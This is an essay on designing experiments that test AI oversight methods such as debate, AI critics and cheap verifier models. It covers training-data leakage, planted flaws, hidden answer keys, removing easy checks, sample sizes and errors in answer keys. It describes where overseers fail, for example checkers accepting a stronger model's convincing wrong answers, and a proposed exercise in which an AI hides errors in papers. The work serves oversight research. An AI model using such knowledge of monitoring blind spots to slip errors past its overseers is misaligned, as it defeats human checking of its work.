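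Whether a question is hard for outsiders depends on who they are. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used 100 questions about ten little-known developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). These questions were much easier for language models than for the human judges. GPT-5.2 gave the right answer about 85% of the time before reading a debate.

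Judges who know some of the answers can make an oversight method look better than it is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam questions from Bowman and colleagues' chatbot experiment. Participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain came from participants giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the chatbot's.

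A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. People alone scored 57% on four-option questions, which is what they would get if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they accepted the chatbot's answer to the other 57%, and it was right 66% of the time, they would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.66 ≈ 81%

They actually scored 75%. The chatbot was probably less accurate than usual on the questions people did not know, so 81% is likely too high. Still, the whole improvement could have happened without anyone checking a claim. An experimenter can test for this by asking judges for their own answers first, then comparing their final accuracy with what the simple strategy would have achieved.

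### Research finished after the model's training data ends

Recent research can supply questions that no model has seen answered. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an AI system the notes, code and meeting records from the first part of a completed project, then comparing its continuation with what people did. They also propose having non-experts try, with AI help, to solve a research problem that specialists have already solved.

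Few results are suitable, and each new model makes many of them too old to use. Bowkis and colleagues point out that using weaker models, whose training data ends earlier, would leave more results to choose from. However, experimenters would then be testing oversight of less capable systems than those that worry them.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes two ways results can leak. In feature leakage, the system receives information that was not available at the time, such as the revised version of a figure. In parametric leakage, the model learned the outcome during training. Experimenters can reduce feature leakage by controlling which documents the system sees, but this does not reduce parametric leakage.

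*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses the example of a model reading a 2021 statement by the US Federal Reserve. If its training data included later commentary, the model can remember that inflation rose instead of inferring from the statement that it will. One test for this is to give the model only the date and ask what happened. Another is to compare versions of the model with different training cutoffs. But these tests need many outcomes, and a single year of economic data has too few to show whether a model remembers particular quarters.

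Developers' stated cutoff dates give little protection against a model already knowing the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that a model knows nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the exact date. It may have guessed, since the press was already discussing the possibility of a visit that October. The safest rule is to use only results that appeared after the model's release.

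Even without a leak, published results are partly predictable. Of the original psychology papers whose studies the Open Science Collaboration repeated, 97% reported a significant effect, so a judge who always predicted one would have been right 97% of the time about what the papers reported without understanding any of them. Since most of those effects did not replicate, an experimenter would do better to use results that other teams have confirmed, including some where the expected effect did not appear.

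### Forecasts that come true or don't

If a test asks about future events, the answers can't leak because they don't exist yet. For example, two AI systems could argue about whether a drug will pass its next trial, an overseer could judge the arguments, and the experimenter could score the verdict when the result arrives. Paleka and colleagues consider questions about the future the best way to evaluate forecasters, but the results can take months or years to arrive.

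Researchers therefore often ask about the past as if it were still the future, which lets answers leak again. For example, a researcher in 2025 might reuse the 2021 question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can be scored in 2025 only if the answer is no. A model that has the current date can therefore infer the answer. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set and 10% in another had answers that could be inferred this way. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only questions that they could already have scored whatever the answer turned out to be.

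Search engines also leak information from after the cutoff, even when the user restricts results to before a certain date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only later. A model may also find or remember people's published forecasts of the same event and copy them.

Outcomes are a noisy answer key even when nothing leaks. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect judge who predicts it will still be wrong 30% of the time. Outcomes can also depend on one another. If 50 questions about American politics all depend mainly on who wins an election, a model that answers them as if one candidate is certain to win will score either very well or very badly, and the 50 questions will provide little more information than one would.

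### Work with flaws that someone planted

An experimenter who plants an error in a piece of work knows where it is, so they can check whether a judge found that error or rejected the work for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five test sets for oversight research, one each on medicine, science, mathematics and programming, and a mixed set that includes law and the invented language Lojban. Some of the flaws are planted, and others are mistakes that models made without being told to.

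One of the sets, GPQA Diamond Plus, has a correct and a deceptive solution to each of 191 GPQA questions. GPT-4 drafted the solutions, and specialists made most of the deceptive ones subtler, aiming to mislead non-experts who had a search engine and a calculator. For the programming set, GPT-4 added a subtle bug to working programs, and the researchers ran tests to confirm that each program now failed.

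This work takes specialists a long time. The doctors who reviewed a model's answers to medical questions spent a median of 29 minutes on each.

Planted flaws may leave traces that have nothing to do with the reasoning. Specialists edited 165 of the draft deceptive solutions to GPQA questions but only 45 of the correct ones, so a judge might learn to associate signs of human editing with deception. In the programming set, people wrote the correct programs and GPT-4 modified the flawed ones. An experimenter could check for such traces by training a simple classifier on the solutions without the questions. If it does better than chance, judges may be able to as well. Paleka and colleagues found a similar weakness in forecasting questions made from news reports, where simple classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

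Material that is meant to be sound can also have flaws. In the programming set, reviewers found problems in 323 of 648 explanations that had reached the right verdict about a program. The experimenter might count a judge's correct objection to one of these problems as a false alarm. Recchia and colleagues excluded these explanations from their main analysis.

They also acknowledge that planted flaws may differ from the flaws a model would introduce if it were trying to deceive people. Bowkis and colleagues propose a closer imitation, in which one team tells an AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find the errors with AI help. The experimenter would know which errors the first team asked for, though the AI system might add others by mistake.

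### A hidden answer key

The simplest option is to take a task with an answer key and hide the key from the checker. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) used this design to study a common way of saving money. A small "student" model answers every question, a stronger model checks the answers, and a stronger model replaces any that the checker rejects. The checker saw the problem and the student's working, but not the right answer.

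When GPT-4o-mini checked school mathematics, the false acceptance rate rose from 0.12 for a student model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.55 for one with 14 billion, then stayed roughly level up to 32 billion. The larger students made fewer but more convincing mistakes. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that checkers miss more of a strong model's errors.

Rajput and colleagues then tried to improve a student with 7 billion parameters by training it on the corrected answers to questions it had failed, but the training made it worse. Scoring against the hidden key showed that between 14% and 32% of the answers users would have received were wrong, depending on the round of training. The error rate according to the checker did not reveal this. It stayed near 3% throughout because the checker had already accepted most of these wrong answers and accepted them again.

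The study comes from a small company, AltSlate Labs, and covers only mathematics. Each training experiment ran once, so the rise from 14% to 32% might differ if someone repeated it. The comparison of student sizes involved no training, so this doesn't affect it, but its false acceptance rates come from fairly small numbers of wrong answers. For the 14-billion-parameter student, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.44 to 0.66.

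Hiding the key did not make the task fuzzy. On hard competition problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the 7-billion-parameter student's wrong answers, while the stronger GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini accepted only 5% to 9%. A strong checker can solve the problem itself and compare the results, so it can reconstruct much of the hidden key. (GPT-4.1 was also too strict. It rejected 46% of answers when only 39% were wrong, which means that it rejected about 15% of the right ones.)

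Nobody can reconstruct the answer this way when the question is whether a test for hidden goals will work on a future model. Math problems with a hidden answer key therefore represent cases where the overseer isn't skilled enough to judge an answer, but they are a poor guide to questions with no agreed criteria for judging one.

Rajput and colleagues suggest extending their design to tasks such as reviewing code quality, using a panel of expensive models as the answer key. They would first confirm that the panel is reliable on mathematics. They have not tried this, and a panel that is reliable on mathematics may not be reliable on code quality.

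### Which other checks have to go?

A judge without the answer key may still have other easy ways to check. Removing each one has a price.

| Cheap check | How to remove it | What the experiment loses |
|---|---|---|
| Verified quotations | Keep the quotations but remove the marks that show which are genuine | Judges may distrust true evidence that a real overseer could confirm |
| Substituting an answer back into the problem | Ask for something that judges cannot substitute, such as the number of solutions | Many natural problems, and the new question may be harder |
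| Running code | Show judges the program only as text | Realism, since reviewers normally run programs |
| Web search | Block it, or drop questions that a search answers | Judges' usual source of background knowledge, or the easier questions |
| Telltale style | Have the same writer or model rewrite right and wrong answers | Real clues such as hesitation, and rewriting may add or remove errors |

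Substitution is a check that's easy to overlook. Someone who can't solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 can still confirm that x = 3 is a solution, because 9 − 15 + 6 = 0. If the question asks how many solutions a complicated equation has, the judge can't check the answer "two" by substituting it into the equation.

Recchia and colleagues limited their medical questions to those whose answers did not appear on the first page of Google results in May 2024. An experimenter who reuses the questions should repeat the search, because the results change.

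Web search can also be a worse check than it seems. In one of the experiments in *Confirmation bias*, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. An experimenter should therefore measure whether an easy check improves accuracy before removing it. If it doesn't, removing it can't show whether an oversight method depends on good checks.

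Some easy checks remain because the oversight method itself supplies them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge saw each problem and a proposed solution, but not the tests or the correct answer. A critic could still point to an input that would make a program fail, or to an inconsistency in a completed pattern, and the judge only had to follow that one case. For the three pairs of models where debate helped, adding a critic reduced the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points. The paper treats success on fuzzier tasks as an untested hypothesis, and many fuzzy questions have no equivalent of a failing input.

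### The same questions with and without a check

An experimenter can learn how much an oversight method depends on an easy check by varying both in the same experiment. Suppose the method is an AI critic that lists possible bugs in a program, and the check is running the program. The programming set in *FindTheFlaws* would suit this experiment because it has more than 600 usable programs, about half of them flawed.

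1. Recruit judges who know some programming, and give them ten minutes per program. (The experienced programmers who reviewed this set were right 98% of the time, which would leave a critic almost nothing to improve.)
2. Write all the critiques in advance, so that judges who can run the code see the same critiques as those who cannot.
3. Assign judges at random to one of four conditions: alone or with the critic, and with or without permission to run the code.
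4. Use the same programs in every condition, but never show a judge the same program twice.
5. Score the verdicts against the hidden tests.

The table shows invented results, with two possible outcomes when judges cannot run the code.

| | Judge alone | Judge with critic | Benefit of critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can run the code | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
| Cannot run the code, outcome A | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
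| Cannot run the code, outcome B | 65% | 65% | 0 points |

In both outcomes, the accuracy of judges with the critic falls from 75% to 65%. An experimenter who tested only those judges might conclude that the critic depends on the cheap check. In outcome A this would be wrong, because the task became harder for everyone and the critic helped as much as before. In outcome B it would be right, because the critic no longer helps at all. The number that matters is the fall in the critic's benefit, which is zero in A and, in B,

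(75 − 65) − (65 − 65) = 10 points

This is the comparison missing from Kenton and colleagues' nine tasks.

### How many judgements are enough?

The standard formula for comparing two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, that differ by d is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where n is the number of independent judgements in each arm (each condition of the experiment). The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a fall from 75% to 65%, an experimenter needs

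7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2275) / 0.01 ≈ 325 judgements per arm

The fall in benefit depends on four accuracies, each with its own random error, so all four go inside the brackets. For outcome B this gives

7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.1875 + 0.2275 + 0.2275) / 0.01 ≈ 680 judgements per arm

This is about twice as many per arm, and there are now four arms instead of two. The whole experiment needs around 2,700 judgements, which would take 450 hours at ten minutes each. At the 29 minutes doctors spent on each medical question, it would take about 1,300 hours.

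Smaller experiments can detect only very large effects. With 100 judgements per arm, the benefit would have to fall by about 26 points for the experiment to have the same 80% chance of detecting the change. The recent study of debate with human judges collected 507 judgements across five experiments. That was enough to detect a 16-point improvement, but it would be too few for this design unless the effect was very large.

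These numbers assume that judgements are independent, and they usually aren't. One judge may be careful and another careless, so ten judgements from the same person provide less information than one each from ten people. If each judge makes m judgements, with a correlation of ρ between them, the experimenter must multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judgements per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and each arm needs about 1,300 judgements. Reusing programs causes a similar problem, because a thousand judgements on 20 programs would provide a lot of information about those programs but little about others.

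### When removing a check makes the task harder

Outcome A in the table is simple because the benefit stays at exactly 10 points. In practice, a method's benefit can change only because judges start from a different accuracy. Suppose a critic always doubles the odds that a judge is right. A judge at 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1, which double to 3 to 1, or 75%. A judge at 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which double to 8 to 1, or 89%. The critic is equally effective by this measure, but it adds 15 points for the first judge and 9 for the second.

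An experimenter could deal with this by adding two more arms in which judges can run the code but have less time. The time limit should bring their unaided accuracy down to that of judges who can't run the code. If the critic helps the hurried judges much more than the judges who can't run the code, the missing check is a better explanation than task difficulty. The extra arms would bring the total to about 4,000 judgements.

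When a check is missing, judges may also trust the critic more or give up. Asking them how they reached each verdict would help distinguish these reactions from a real inability to check.

### When the answer key is wrong

Harder questions tend to have less certain answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very difficult questions, reports that experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of its public answers, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The latter figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to count an answer as disputed.

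Disagreement is not the same as error, but errors in the key weaken an experiment quickly. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that the key is wrong for a share e of them, and that judges' mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the key. A judge whose real accuracy is a will appear to have an accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 15% of the answer key is wrong, a true accuracy of 75% would be measured as 67.5%, and 65% as 60.5%. The 10-point difference shrinks to 7 points, so detecting it takes about 730 judgements per arm instead of 325.

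Keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong can greatly increase the share of errors in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions, and a model answers 90% of all questions correctly. The model will be marked wrong on nearly all of those 30, and it will also get 97 of the other 970 wrong. Errors in the key will then affect almost a quarter of the questions kept (about 30 of 127), up from 3%.

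Recchia and colleagues may have met this problem. They chose medical questions that GPT-4 had mostly got wrong, according to the official answers. The doctors who reviewed the questions agreed with those answers only 51% to 59% of the time. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two doctors chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether the doctors or the official answers were wrong, or whether British and American practice differed.

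*ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemical explanations, shows one way to check an answer key. Eight chemists answered 600 questions without seeing the papers the questions were based on. On average they chose the official answer 73.3% of the time, but at least five of the eight chose it on 94% of the questions. Two or three chemists missed each of 414 questions. If another answer had been equally good, those chemists should have tended to choose the same one, but on 321 of these questions they chose different ones.

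This audit works only if experts make different mistakes. If they share a bias, as on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, a wrong answer key could pass the audit. An experimenter who relied on that key would favour oversight methods that encourage the shared mistake.

### Fuzzy tasks chosen because they have labels

Experimenters can reduce errors in the answer key by dropping disputed questions, but this also removes the fuzziest ones. Recchia and colleagues reported results only for the 222 medical questions on which at least one doctor agreed with the official answer. In their set of arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, they left out the roughly 18% of sentences that only some of the reviewers had criticised. These are sensible ways to get a trustworthy score, but the score only measures how well a method does where experts agree.

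Each source of answers has a similar bias. Specialists write questions that have one defensible answer, completed research leaves out projects that nobody could finish, and planted flaws include only those that somebody could imagine. Forecasting sites prefer questions that interest competitive forecasters. Paleka and colleagues judged that more than 90% of the questions in one set made from news reports were too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. The same bias could explain why Leike's team saw no benefit from reasoning on the fuzzy tasks it had labels for.

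An experimenter can at least measure this bias by choosing the tasks before knowing which have answers. For example, a team could draw 200 decisions at random from the records of real safety research, then have experts spend a fixed amount of time trying to settle each one. If the experts settled only 60, the team could test oversight methods on those and report that the results did not cover the other 140. It could also compare the two groups to see whether the unsettled decisions depended more on predictions about future models.

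*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) compares models on questions whose answers nobody can fully check. AI systems criticise one another's answers, and judges decide only whether a specific, falsifiable claim holds. The benchmark then ranks the models by how often they win these disputes. This method needs no answer key, but it doesn't show how often the judges are wrong, which an oversight experiment has to measure.
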